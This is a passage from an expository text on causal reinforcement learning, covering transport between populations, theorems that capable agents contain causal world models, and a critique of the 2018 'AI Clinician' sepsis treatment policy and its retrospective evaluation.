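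Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius addressed this problem in 2021 with a measure of how much influence an agent has in its current state. It is the mutual information between the action and an object's next state, given the current state:

influence on object j in state s = average over actions a of KL[ P(s′ⱼ | s, a) ‖ P(s′ⱼ | s) ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, and P(s′ⱼ | s) is the average over the agent's actions. Suppose an arm next to a cup pushes or waits with equal probability, and the cup moves 90% of the time after a push and 10% of the time otherwise. The influence is 0.53 bits, out of a maximum of 1. If the cup is out of reach, the influence is 0.

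Seitzer and colleagues used the measure to reward exploration in states where the agent has influence, and to replay experience from those states more often. This made learning more efficient in simulated robotic tasks. Random exploration rarely moves an object, so the steps in which the agent affects something are valuable. But the measure doesn't account for whether the influence is useful, so knocking a cup over can score as highly as picking it up.

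*Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method, ECL, that alternates between the two tasks. ECL uses the learned diagram to look for situations the agent can control, then uses the data from those situations to improve the diagram.

### How much the structure has helped

The theory predicts the largest gains when data are scarce, and *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning* (2025) found the same. Its method, CADY, plans using a probability for each arrow in the causal diagram instead of a single fixed diagram. On two simulated control tasks, it outperformed larger models early in training and was about as good or better once there was more data.

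Zhao and colleagues tested transfer on simulated control tasks in which actions took effect after random delays. Starting from a model trained on an easier or harder related task usually led to faster learning than starting from scratch, and final performance was usually no worse. Results got worse when they removed the components that represent interactions between parts of the state, so the structure probably helped. However, the method's "causal graph" is a pattern of connections inside a neural network, and good transfer does not show that those connections match the real causes.

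*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds misleading inputs to CartPole, the pole-balancing task, and reports that its CausalPPO algorithm closed 99.8% to 100% of the resulting performance gap. But CausalPPO ignores these inputs by construction. The result shows how much it helps to know which inputs to ignore, but it is not evidence that a program can find them.

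*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical challenges, reports no known real-world deployment of an online algorithm that explicitly uses a causal diagram to learn faster.

### What must stay the same

Suppose the one-visit clinic has run a trial and found recovery rates of 0.70 with the drug and 0.55 without it. A clinic in another town wants to use these results, but 80% of its patients are severe cases, compared with 50% at the first clinic. If the drug works the same way in both towns, the rates in the new town will be

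with the drug: 0.8 · 0.5 + 0.2 · 0.9 = 0.58

without it: 0.8 · 0.3 + 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.40

This is an example of transport, which combines causal effects from one population with information about another. With an asterisk for the new population, the formula is

P\*(y | do(a)) = Σ P(y | do(a), z) · P\*(z), summing over the values z of variables recorded before treatment

To check whether the formula applies, the analyst adds a marker to the causal diagram for each variable whose mechanism may differ between the populations, draws an arrow from the marker to that variable, and removes all arrows into the action, since the new policy will set it. The variables z are sufficient if conditioning on them blocks every path from the markers to the outcome. Here the marker points to severity, and conditioning on severity blocks its path to recovery. If the new town had a resistant strain of the disease,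 another marker would point directly to recovery, and no choice of z could block that path.

A policy can remain the best choice in a new population even when its average outcome changes. Giving everyone the drug is best in both towns because the drug helps both kinds of patients. In the earlier variant where the drug harms mild patients, the rule "treat only severe patients" also carries over, but if severity isn't observed, the best policy depends on the population. Treating everyone is better than treating nobody when 80% of patients are severe (0.52 against 0.40), but treating nobody is better when 20% are severe (0.70 against 0.58).

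If an MDP's reward changes but its transition mechanisms stay the same, the transition model carries over, but the old Q-function and policy generally do not. Environments can also differ in how earlier decision-makers chose their actions, as long as the analyst has identified the effects of the actions in each environment.

Differences between environments can also reveal which relationships are causal. At the original clinic, 54% of patients on the drug recover. At another clinic with the same kinds of patients, where physicians toss a coin to decide who gets the drug, 70% do. But at both clinics, the recovery rate on the drug is 50% for severe patients and 90% for mild ones. An analyst looking for predictions that hold everywhere would therefore have to take severity into account.

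This approach, called invariant prediction, assumes that the outcome's own mechanism doesn't change. It also needs environments that differ in the right ways. In an example from Da Costa Cunha and colleagues, a car trained in sunny California associates a blue sky with safety. Data from ten more sunny cities would not correct this association.

### Transport when a cause is hidden

The calculation for the new town used severity. If neither clinic records it, the proxies from the earlier section can take its place. At the first clinic, the bridge values for the drug were 0.367 for a positive lab test and 1.033 for a negative one. The new clinic needs only the lab test. With 80% severe patients, 68% of its tests will be positive (0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.2), so the estimated recovery rate with the drug is

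0.68 · 0.367 + 0.32 · 1.033 = 0.58

which is correct. The bridge carries over because it averages to the right recovery rate for each kind of patient, however many there are of each. The test must be equally accurate in both towns, and the drug must work equally well for each kind of patient.

*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, October 2026) develops a general method for such problems. The method combines datasets from several source environments, none of which has to be sufficient by itself, and uses instruments or proxies to handle the hidden causes. The analyst solves a system of equations for the bridge functions, builds a confidence set around the solution, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case value over that set. For contextual bandits with simple linear models, the upper bound on the loss relative to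 the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as much data.

The method extends to confounded MDPs with a fixed number of steps, assuming linear models and normally distributed noise in the transitions. It requires assumptions about the proxies or instruments and about which mechanisms the environments share. The confidence set accounts for sampling error but not for the possibility that these assumptions are false.

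An agent often doesn't know what has changed in its environment. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) treats possible changes as interventions on a factored model. The agent maintains a joint belief about the current state and which change has occurred, and plans with that belief as in any POMDP.

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove that some such memory is unavoidable. Suppose two environments look identical at a decision point but require opposite actions, and the wrong action loses one unit of value. Suppose also that every good policy reaches this point, and that discounting halves the weight of what happens there. If an agent's overall value is within 0.05 of the best possible in both, the distributions of its memory at that point in the two environments must differ by at least 0.8, on a scale where 0 means identical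 and 1 means no overlap.

### Do capable agents learn causal models anyway?

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that adapts well to enough changes must have learned an approximate causal model. The proof recovers this model from the agent's choices.

A simplified version of an example from Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, shows how this works. An agent earns 1 if it correctly guesses whether an alarm will ring. When a valve is closed, the alarm stays silent 70% of the time, but an observer who watches the agent doesn't know this. The observer proceeds as follows:

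1. Tell the agent that the valve is closed. A good agent guesses "silent".
2. Tell it that, with probability 1 − q, someone will also force the alarm to ring. The chance of silence is now 0.7q.
3. Lower q until the agent switches its guess to "ring". This happens when 0.7q = 0.5, at q = 5/7.
4. Divide 0.5 by 5/7 to get 0.7, the probability of silence with the valve closed.

The observer then repeats this with the valve open. If the answer is 0.1 instead of 0.7, the valve affects the alarm. (Ceriscioli and Mohan describe the agent's reward as the logical AND of its decision and the outcome, but their calculation uses a reward for matching the outcome, as here.)

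In the general theorem, the agent makes one decision and knows how the environment has changed. The possible changes are all mixtures of "local" interventions, which alter a variable in a way that doesn't depend on any other variable, for example by fixing, shifting or reversing it. If the agent responds optimally to all of them, its policies determine the causal diagram and all the probabilities for the variables that affect its reward, except in a few finely tuned environments. If its regret is at most a small δ, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the recovered diagram may lack very weak arrows. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after any such change.

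These assumptions are strong. Each of 20 yes-or-no variables can be left alone, reversed, or fixed at either value, which gives about a trillion combinations even before mixing. The proof doesn't use all of them, but the agent must handle changes to variables it has never observed, without further training. One could object that assuming an agent can do this almost amounts to assuming that it understands the environment's causes. Richens and Everitt reply that the result is still surprising, because the policies seem to depend only on how each change affects the reward, yet one can infer from them how the other variables affect one another.

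The 2024 theorem also excludes tasks where the action affects the reward by changing the environment, including ordinary MDPs with a separate choice at each step. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) remove this restriction in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* and apply the result to POMDPs. The algorithm in their shorter paper requires exactly optimal policies, and it doesn't recover the mechanisms of the variables that the action affects directly, which are often the ones that matter most in reinforcement learning.

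### Agents that can reach many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask what an agent must know to reach many goals in one unchanging environment. An observer gives the agent a choice between two goals, both of which require n tries of action a in state s. The agent chooses with its first move. If it moves "left", it succeeds when at most k of the tries lead to state s′, and if it moves "right", it succeeds when more than k do.

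Suppose the true probability of reaching s′ is 0.3 and n is 100. A perfect agent moves right for every k up to 29 and left from 30 onwards, so the switch reveals a probability of about 0.3. For an agent that achieves at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible success rate on all goals with up to n subgoals, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07. Agents that pursue only immediate goals don't need such a model. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind provides no information about the size of any transition probability.

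The experiment used a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as they learned to reach longer goals. Many goals are necessary because each policy contains little information. A policy that always takes the same one of five actions in each of 20 states contains at most about 46 bits, while the transition table has 1,900 free parameters. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) studies how much an optimal policy for a single goal reveals about the environment.

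Later work weakened the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that act partly at random or see only part of the state, and needed far fewer goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) required only low average regret, and showed that the recovered model supports predictions about interventions but generally not about counterfactuals.

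A model of this kind contains less causal knowledge than the one in the 2024 theorem. Suppose every treatment a hospital offers lowers both infection and fever. An agent could know exactly what follows each treatment without knowing whether the infection causes the fever. This knowledge would be enough to reach any goal with those treatments, but not to predict the effect of a new pill that lowers only the fever. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

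All these theorems concern information that someone could extract from an agent's behaviour. They do not show that the agent plans with a model, or that it has one resembling a diagram.

### Agents that learned to experiment

In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019), Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning can produce causal reasoning. They trained a neural network that had a memory, using thousands of small causal systems with five variables each, one of them hidden. The network had four steps to gather information about a system. The environment then set one variable to −5 and told the network which one, and the network had to choose the variable with the highest value. Choosing at random earns −1.25 on average, and merely avoiding the variable at −5 earns 0.

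The test used 408 systems whose diagrams did not match any in training, even after relabelling the variables. A network that could only observe earned more reward than the best possible method based on correlations alone. Its advantage appeared only when the variable at −5 had causes, the case in which setting a variable differs from observing it at the same value. A network that could set variables did better still when a hidden cause was involved, although its advantage across all systems was only marginally significant (p = 0.06).

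*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed that an agent can learn by imitation how to discover and use the causal structure of new systems. In the demonstrations it imitated, an expert set each of five variables in turn to see its effects, then used the results to maximise one of the variables. Variable D never affected variable E in these demonstrations. In the new systems, D was the strongest influence on E or lay on the main path to it. The agent ran its own experiments, discovered this and earned close to the maximum reward.

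This is consistent with the rule that passive records can't generally reveal the effects of actions, because the demonstrations included experiments and the imitator could experiment too. The expert also had no private information, since it learned about each system from the same results that the imitator saw. The imitator learned a method for finding causes, which it could apply to causes it had never seen.

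Lampinen and colleagues also gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, four worked examples of experiments to find out whether an object's colour, shape or texture mattered. The examples covered only two of these properties, and the model could apply the strategy to the third only when the examples included explanations or reasoning. Chinchilla dates from 2022 and was trained only to predict text, so this is weak evidence about the limits of current models. All of these experiments involved only a handful of variables, far fewer than most practical problems.

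### Explicit structure or varied training

These results support the view that an agent can acquire causal knowledge without anyone giving it a diagram. But the theorems assume an agent that already performs well, and don't show that training will produce one. Richens and Everitt note that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data do not identify. For example, reports of randomised trials would help in a way that more records from the original clinic would not.

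The argument for scale therefore depends on varied experience. Such experience is easy to generate in a simulator, or for software that can run its own tests, and a large flexible model will probably learn the structure it needs from it. An explicit causal diagram is more useful when data are scarce, or when the records are fixed and confounded and someone has to supply the information they lack.

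An explicit diagram can also do lasting harm if it is wrong. Suppose a drug cures 90% of patients who take it with food and 10% of those who don't, and half of patients take it with food. A factored model with no arrow from food to recovery would predict a 50% chance of recovery for every patient. More data would only narrow its estimate around 50%, while a flexible model that included food as an input would soon learn the two separate rates.

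## Judging whether a causal method has helped

A causal method can come with a correct theorem and still produce a harmful policy, if the data do not meet the theorem's assumptions. Someone who reads that a causal method beat an ordinary one can run seven checks:

| Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| What was hidden, and from whom? | The study lists the learner's inputs but not what the original decision-makers saw |
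| Did the researchers know the causal diagram, learn it or assume it? | The method uses the simulator's own diagram, but the conclusions are about settings where nobody has one |
| Did they try a wrong diagram? | Every result uses the correct one |
| Do the records cover what the new policy would do? | The study gives the number of records but no effective sample size |
| How did they choose the sensitivity limit? | The only reason for the limit is that the conclusion holds there |
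| Do the baselines have memory? | The causal method uses the history, but the ordinary one sees only the current observation |
| Did a randomised test follow? | All the evidence comes from old records |

If an early check fails, the later ones may not matter. For example, a million records with excellent overlap are little help if they omit the main reason treatment was given.

A wrong diagram is easy to test in a simulator, and it can reverse a conclusion. Suppose that at the clinic where the drug is a pill, severe patients take it more often than mild ones, contrary to the front-door assumption. With a prescription, 90% of severe patients and 70% of mild ones take it, and without one, 30% and 10% do. Prescribing to everyone instead of nobody would then raise the recovery rate by 9 percentage points, but the front-door estimate is 6. If the figures are instead 95% and 50% with a prescription,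 and 50% and 5% without, the true gain is 7 points, but the method estimates a loss of 5.

Memory helps when a hidden cause persists. Suppose there are two equally common types of patient, each type responds to a different drug, and nobody records the type. Over one patient's ten visits, a program without memory chooses the right drug five times on average. A causal method that infers the type from the first result averages 9.5, but so does any program that remembers which drug failed.

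### The sepsis policy of 2018

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented a policy for giving intravenous fluids and vasopressors in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They used 17,083 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-III and described each patient by 48 variables at four-hour intervals. They grouped similar descriptions into 750 states and divided the doses into 25 combinations. The reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death. They counted how often each action led from one state to another, left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, and solved the resulting MDP.

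They repeated this with 500 different groupings. Using weighted importance sampling on held-out patients, they chose the policy with the highest lower confidence bound, then evaluated it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. Its estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the physicians' decisions. Patients whose actual doses were closest to those the policy recommended also had the lowest mortality.

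A value of 84.5 implies that at most about 8% of patients would die, whereas 16.4% of the patients in those hospitals died. Adjusting two existing treatments would therefore have to halve mortality, yet Komorowski and colleagues themselves note that 10 to 15 years of attempts to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had failed. Such a large estimated gain is a reason to look for errors.

The 48 variables omit some of what a physician notices at the bedside, and we can't tell from the records how much that mattered. Grouping patients into states discards more information. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of grouping on similar sepsis data, using 100 groups. When they repeated the grouping from new random starting points, the resulting policies matched the original policy on only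 26% of treatment choices.

The program could also use some lab results that the physicians did not yet have, because the database dates each result by when staff took the sample. This does not necessarily bias the estimated effects of treatment, but a policy running in real time would not have those results.

An exclusion rule may have caused another bias. To leave out patients whose treatment had been withdrawn, the researchers removed anyone who had received vasopressors, was off them when the recorded period ended, and died within 24 hours of that point. Patients who came off vasopressors and survived stayed in the data. Stopping vasopressors will therefore look safer than it was, unless all the removed patients were receiving end-of-life care.

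The paper has no causal diagram and does not bound the effect that hidden causes could have on its results. Treating the 750 states as an MDP amounts to assuming that they capture every common cause of treatment and survival. The closest the paper came to testing a wrong model was re-estimating the physicians' behaviour with 500 different groupings. The new policy's lower confidence bound was above the physicians' upper bound in 66.4% of these tests, but all of them assumed that there were no hidden causes. The baselines were the physicians, a random policy and a policy of giving neither drug, and did not include a learner with a memory of the patient's history.

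### What the critics found

Gottesman and colleagues also learned a policy of this kind with 750 states and checked how often patients' recorded treatment matched it. Only about 25 of the 3,855 test patients had received the recommended treatment at every step. Their stays in intensive care were unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals instead of 13.

Komorowski and colleagues avoided weights of exactly zero by letting their policy depart from its recommendation 1% of the time. But if that 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, each is about 2,400 times less likely than the recommended action. Patients whose treatment matched the recommendations throughout can therefore still dominate the estimate.

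In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out that in most of the original paper's 500 models, a policy of never giving either drug had a higher estimated value than the physicians' policy. They argued that importance weighting leaves out hard cases in which the program and the physicians disagree, so deaths in those cases don't lower the program's estimated value.

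Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They agreed that the estimate for the no-drug policy reflects only the healthiest patients, but denied that their own policy had the same problem, because it gives more vasopressor than the physicians did.

I don't find this defence convincing. Importance weighting can correct for severity if the states capture it and if severely ill patients sometimes go untreated. The result for the no-drug policy suggests that at least one of these conditions fails. The estimate for the learned policy also depends on the states capturing severity, and on enough similar patients having received the recommended doses. The policy's use of more drugs doesn't show that the patients whose treatment matched it are typical.

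The reply also reports that the researchers tested the fitted model by simulating the physicians' policy. The model predicted a mortality of 22.47%, and the actual figure was 22.5%. However, a confounded model can pass this test. At the one-visit clinic, a model fitted without severity reproduces the physicians' recovery rate of 64.5% exactly, but its estimates for both treatments are wrong.

The low mortality among patients whose doses matched the recommendations is also weak evidence that a policy is good. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses for three policies: a learned one, a random one and one that never treats. All three had the lowest mortality where the gap was zero. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, and most recommended doses are small compared with the largest ones. Even a bad policy can therefore look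 good on this measure.

The reply is stronger on the attempted reproduction. Jeter and colleagues used 5,366 patients who had received both drugs, and one-hour steps instead of four-hour ones. They described a patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours while their version of the program recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was one selected patient and a different model, so it doesn't show what the original policy would have done.

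Jeter and colleagues' criticism of the four-hour steps still seems right. If a patient's blood pressure falls and a vasopressor restores it within one step, the summary of that step may show someone with normal pressure receiving the drug. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was coarse and said their system was far from ready to be used as a medical device.

Komorowski and his co-author Aldo Faisal also helped write *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019). It advises readers to ask whether the program had access to every variable that influenced the decisions, how many patients the estimate is actually based on, and whether the policy will behave as intended in future. It concludes that learning from observational records is most reliable for refining existing practice.

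### Tests since 2018

When the original paper came out, Imperial BRC (2018), a research centre involved in the work, said the next step was a trial in UK hospitals. MedPath's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* describes a plan to run the system in two hospital trusts, first without showing its advice to the doctors on duty, then with the advice displayed. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) separately assessed the system against four clinical hazards in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*.

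A later pilot has 64 participants, including doctors and patients, according to Veeva's trial listing. MedPath lists outcomes including whether doctors agree with a suggested dose, would change their prescription, or would step in if a machine gave the dose automatically. These outcomes can show whether doctors accept the advice, but not whether it saves lives.

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested how physicians use advice from a different sepsis model. Using weighted importance sampling on the records of 6,928 patients, they estimated that the model's recommendations had a value 2.97 points higher than the physicians' decisions. Among patients for whom the viable treatments varied most, the estimated value of the recommendations was 1.43 points lower than that of the physicians' decisions,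 though the confidence interval included zero.

They then randomised 228 physicians to one of three kinds of advice on difficult written cases. Each physician also had one case without advice. Five experts had rated the possible treatments beforehand. Physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time without advice and 56.3% of the time when they saw a single recommendation, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.077). Always following the recommendation would have given an optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time, but physicians often improved on bad advice by choosing a similar but better treatment. The value of following a policy can therefore differ greatly from the value of showing its recommendations to a physician.

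Research on vasopressin, another drug for septic shock, shows how fragile a retrospective estimate can be. *ABC’S of AI* (2026) discusses a study in which Kalitmouttou and colleagues used the records of more than 14,000 patients to learn a policy for when to start the drug. They projected that following the policy would lower the odds of death by 19%. An E-value measures how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain away such a result. With an E-value of 1.46, the example in *ABC’S of AI*, a hidden cause could do so if its associations with treatment and with death both had a risk ratio of 1.46. For comparison, severe illness at the one-visit clinic was nine times as common among treated patients as among untreated ones.

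*Septischer Schock* (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, November 2026) reported that earlier vasopressin does not lower mortality in septic shock. This doesn't show whether the learned policy works, because that policy chooses a time for each patient. Randomised trials can also compare fixed rules, as in the *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial, where hospitals start vasopressin at either a low or a high dose of the first drug. A direct test of the learned policy would compare it with usual care.

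### Benchmarks with artificial confounding

Most tests of causal methods create confounding by hiding inputs in a simulator, as with the masks over the Atari screens. Researchers can then run any policy and measure its true value. But they choose what to hide, often something the demonstrator relied on heavily, while everything else stays perfectly recorded. In hospital data, there may be many weaker hidden causes, each leaving traces elsewhere in the records. A good score on a masked simulator shows that a method can work under its assumptions, but not that an analyst could tell when those assumptions hold.

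The December 2025 survey by da Costa Cunha and colleagues introduces eleven environments in four groups:

| Environments | Problem they isolate |
|---|---|
| Three versions of CartPole with different physics and misleading inputs | Relying on inputs that have no effect |
| Two bandits, the grid game FrozenLake, and Blackjack | Hidden common causes |
| Three contextual bandits, for drug dosage, pricing and targeting | Hidden common causes when decisions depend on context |
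| One environment with visual distractions | A change in appearance that should not affect the policy |

Separating the problems makes it easier to see why a method fails, but a hospital or a shop may face several of them at once. The reported results also need the checks above. One of the survey's algorithms, CAE-PPO, infers the hidden confounder from the trajectory and closes 101% of the gap between a standard learner and an oracle. An ordinary learner with memory might also infer the confounder, so the comparison should include one. If the oracle sees the hidden variable, a score above 100% probably reflects noise or an oracle that had not learned the best policy. As with the Atari games, running every method with nothing hidden would help show how much of an advantage comes from handling confounding.

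A more realistic benchmark could start from a randomised trial. Suppose a trial gives the clinic's drug to a random half of severe patients and a random half of mild ones. The researcher keeps all the treated severe patients and untreated mild patients, but only a random ninth of the untreated severe patients and treated mild patients, and then deletes severity from the data. The remaining records give the same misleading recovery rates as those from the one-visit clinic, while the full trial gives the correct ones. The researcher still designs the confounding, but the patients and their responses are real. A trial that randomises every decision, as HeartSteps did, would allow the same test for sequences of decisions.

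### Evidence from deployment

The evidence for new treatment policies is still mostly retrospective. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) discusses a system that learned ventilator settings from records. Among 1,011 patients at the Mayo Clinic, those whose care was closer to the system's recommendations had 3.1 more days off the ventilator, but nobody had assigned patients to receive the recommended care. This resembles the comparison that made random and no-treatment policies look good for sepsis. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also relied on retrospective data. The review *From Protocols to Phenotypes* (2026) reports that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation.

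None of these medical studies randomised patients between a policy learned with a causal method and one learned with an ordinary method. Such trials seem to be very rare, if any exist.

Companies use reinforcement learning for recommendations, auctions, pricing and inventory, and Rawat devotes a chapter to these uses. But a successful deployment doesn't show that a causal correction helped. In many of these settings, companies can also experiment on their users, so they have less need to correct for confounding in their records. A company could test a correction by training two policies on the same logs, one with the correction and one without, then randomly assigning users to the two policies.

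A clinic could do the same. At the one-visit clinic, the policy learned after adjusting for severity treats everyone, and the policy learned from the raw records treats nobody. With true recovery rates of 70% and 55%, a trial with about 160 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the two policies disagreed about only a tenth of patients, the average difference might be a tenth as large, and the trial would need roughly a hundred times as many people. A trial that enrolled only the patients about whom the policies disagree would need far fewer.

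## Where the two frameworks do not match

Any MDP can be written as a structural causal model, but the two frameworks omit and assume different things. Some disputes about these differences are mostly about terminology, while others affect which policy a learner ends up with.

### Is reinforcement learning already causal?

Schulte and Poupart argue that in online learning, an agent can estimate the effects of its actions from the average outcomes it observes, because it also observes what causes those actions. They add that a program's interface defines its possible inputs, so a program is unlikely to be influenced by something it cannot observe, as a drunk gambler might be.

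Gonzalez-Soto and Orihuela Espina (2019) argue in *Reinforcement Learning is not a Causal problem* that the field is not causal, at least "in its current formulation". They separate the situation that inspired the field, an agent acting on its surroundings, from the mathematics, which contains only ordinary conditional probabilities. They argue by analogy with algebra, where the integers form a group under addition but not under multiplication, so methods that solve equations in one structure may fail in the other. Association and causation also differ in structure, because associations have no direction, since P(X, Y) equals both P(X | Y) · P(Y) and P(Y | X) · P(X), whereas causes come before their effects. They suggest that a causal version of the field could use P(s′ | s, do(a)) in the Bellman equation.

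The analogy proves less than intended. Conditioning and intervening are different operations, but they can sometimes give the same result, just as 2 + 2 and 2 · 2 both equal 4. The question is when they agree. Schulte and Poupart use a very similar Bellman equation to answer it, and the order of events supplies the missing causal direction. The distinction between a situation and its formulation is still sound. Bareinboim and colleagues show that the numbers in an MDP can come from observation or from intervention, and that the standard definition does not record which.

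Pearl (2019) argues in *On the Interpretation of do(x)* that an agent can learn the effects of actions by trying them, but needs a causal model to predict the effects of actions it hasn't tried.

Suppose a program sends exercise reminders to a random half of patients. Of those it reminds, 60% exercise, compared with 40% of the others. In both groups, 80% of the patients who exercise recover, and 50% of those who don't. If no hidden cause affects both exercise and recovery, 80% would recover if the clinic made everyone exercise. But the patients who don't exercise despite a reminder may be too ill to benefit. Then only 68% would recover, the same as if the program only reminded everyone. Both explanations fit the data exactly, however many reminders the program sends.

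These four works apply the word "causal" to different things:

| Work | What has to be causal | Answer for online learning |
|---|---|---|
| Schulte and Poupart | The agent's estimates | Yes |
| Gonzalez-Soto and Orihuela Espina | The notation and the operations | No |
| Bareinboim and colleagues | The model's account of where its numbers came from | Only if someone adds the learning regime |
| Pearl | The ability to predict the effects of actions | Yes, for actions already tried |

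I doubt they would disagree about which of the one-visit clinic's numbers are effects of the drug, so most of the dispute is about the word.

It remains unclear how often an online learner observes the causes of the actions in its log. Suppose a program assigns a drug by tossing a coin, but physicians overrule it and give the drug to every severe patient. The program then observes the causes of its own choices, but not what determined which patients got the drug. If the log contains the treatment each patient received, the recovery rate is 63% with the drug and 80% without it, so the drug looks harmful again. If the log contains the program's choices, the rates are 70% after "give" and 65% after "withhold". That 5-point difference is the correct effect of the program's choices, but it understates the effect of the drug.

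### What causal language adds to a POMDP

A sceptic could accept all this and still see no need for a do-operator. At the clinic, severity is the hidden part of a POMDP's state. The physicians' policy b can use it, and the program's policy can't. The probability of a patient's severity, treatment and outcome is

P(u) · b(a | u) · P(y | a, u)

To evaluate a new policy, one replaces b with π and sums over u. Schulte and Poupart list further correspondences. For example, updating a belief about the hidden state is the same operation as inferring the background variables in the first step of computing a counterfactual.

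A POMDP can represent the problem, but the calculation needs three factors that are not in the records if severity is missing: the share of severe patients, the probability of prescribing the drug at each severity, and the probability of recovery for each combination of severity and treatment. With two levels of severity, these factors contain one, two and four unknown numbers, or seven in total, while the records of treatment and recovery supply only three. A program that fits this POMDP to the records will find one of infinitely many solutions that fit equally well, possibly one in which the drug does harm.

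Identification theory asks which conclusions hold in every solution. If the records also include the lab test and the ambulance arrivals from the earlier proxy example, there are 11 unknown numbers and 15 known ones, and the proximal method recovers the rate of 0.70. (Counting is not enough by itself, since a test unrelated to severity would add numbers but no information about it.)

None of this requires causal notation. Tennenholtz and colleagues stated their identification result for POMDPs, although they took the idea of proxies from causal inference. Causal inference mainly contributes the question of whether the available data identify a policy's value, along with methods for answering it. That question does not arise when planning in a known POMDP.

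The statistician Philip Dawid has developed a version of causal inference that needs neither structural functions nor potential outcomes. In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020), he argues that "assisted decision making" would be a better name for most of the field. His central device is a regime indicator, F. At the clinic, F would have three values: everyone gets the drug, nobody gets it, or the physicians decide. F has no probability distribution because it labels the situation rather than a random event within it.

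The simplest causal assumption is then that recovery is independent of F given the treatment received. In other words, patients on the drug recover at the same rate whoever decided to give it to them. This is false at the clinic, but two weaker assumptions are true. Severity has the same distribution in every regime, and so does recovery once we know both severity and treatment. Together they give

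P(y | F = drug for all) = Σ P(y | drug, u, F = physicians decide) · P(u | F = physicians decide)

This is back-door adjustment again, but the derivation uses only conditional independence.

The same device shows how little an MDP lacks. Let F stand for whichever policy is in charge, including the old decision-maker's. The missing causal assumption is that

the reward and next state are independent of F, given the current state and action

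In a confounded MDP this fails.

Dawid also assumes less about causes in his diagrams than Pearl does. In Dawid's diagram of an instrument, the arrow from the instrument to the treatment represents only independences, so the instrument doesn't have to cause the treatment, and the two could instead share a common cause. In an earlier overview, *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014), Dawid compared the field's many rival foundations to the state of probability theory before Kolmogorov, and offered another.

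Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality*, share part of Dawid's concern, although they work with potential outcomes. Users of structural causal models usually assume that the background variables of different functions are independent. Richardson and Robins object that nobody can test this assumption, that it is unnecessary for most purposes, and that it identifies some quantities that no randomised experiment on the observed variables could identify.

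The lighter account seems to be enough for choosing a policy. Its regime indicator describes what would happen to a new patient under each policy, which is all that a policy's value depends on. But it can't settle the untreated patient's claim for compensation. Dawid objected in 2000 that we can never observe counterfactual quantities or check our assumptions about them. Pearl's answer is that they are acceptable as intermediate steps if the final result is testable, just as complex numbers are useful for deriving facts about real ones. This defends using counterfactuals to estimate average effects, but it doesn't help with the compensation claim, where the counterfactual is itself the final result.

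### One state or many variables

An MDP has a state and a fixed list of actions, whereas a causal diagram has many variables. The do-operator can apply to any of these variables, including ones that nobody can set directly, such as a patient's cholesterol level. Critics have asked what such an intervention could mean. Pearl replies that its effect can limit the effects of actions that people can take, and help to predict them.

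The clinic where the drug is a pill shows how. The clinic can only write prescriptions, but the front-door method also estimated that 70% of patients would recover if everyone took the pill and 55% if nobody did. Writing x for whether a patient takes the pill, any action that works only by changing pill-taking has the effect

P(y | do(action)) = Σ P(x | do(action)) · P(y | do(x)), summing over the values of x

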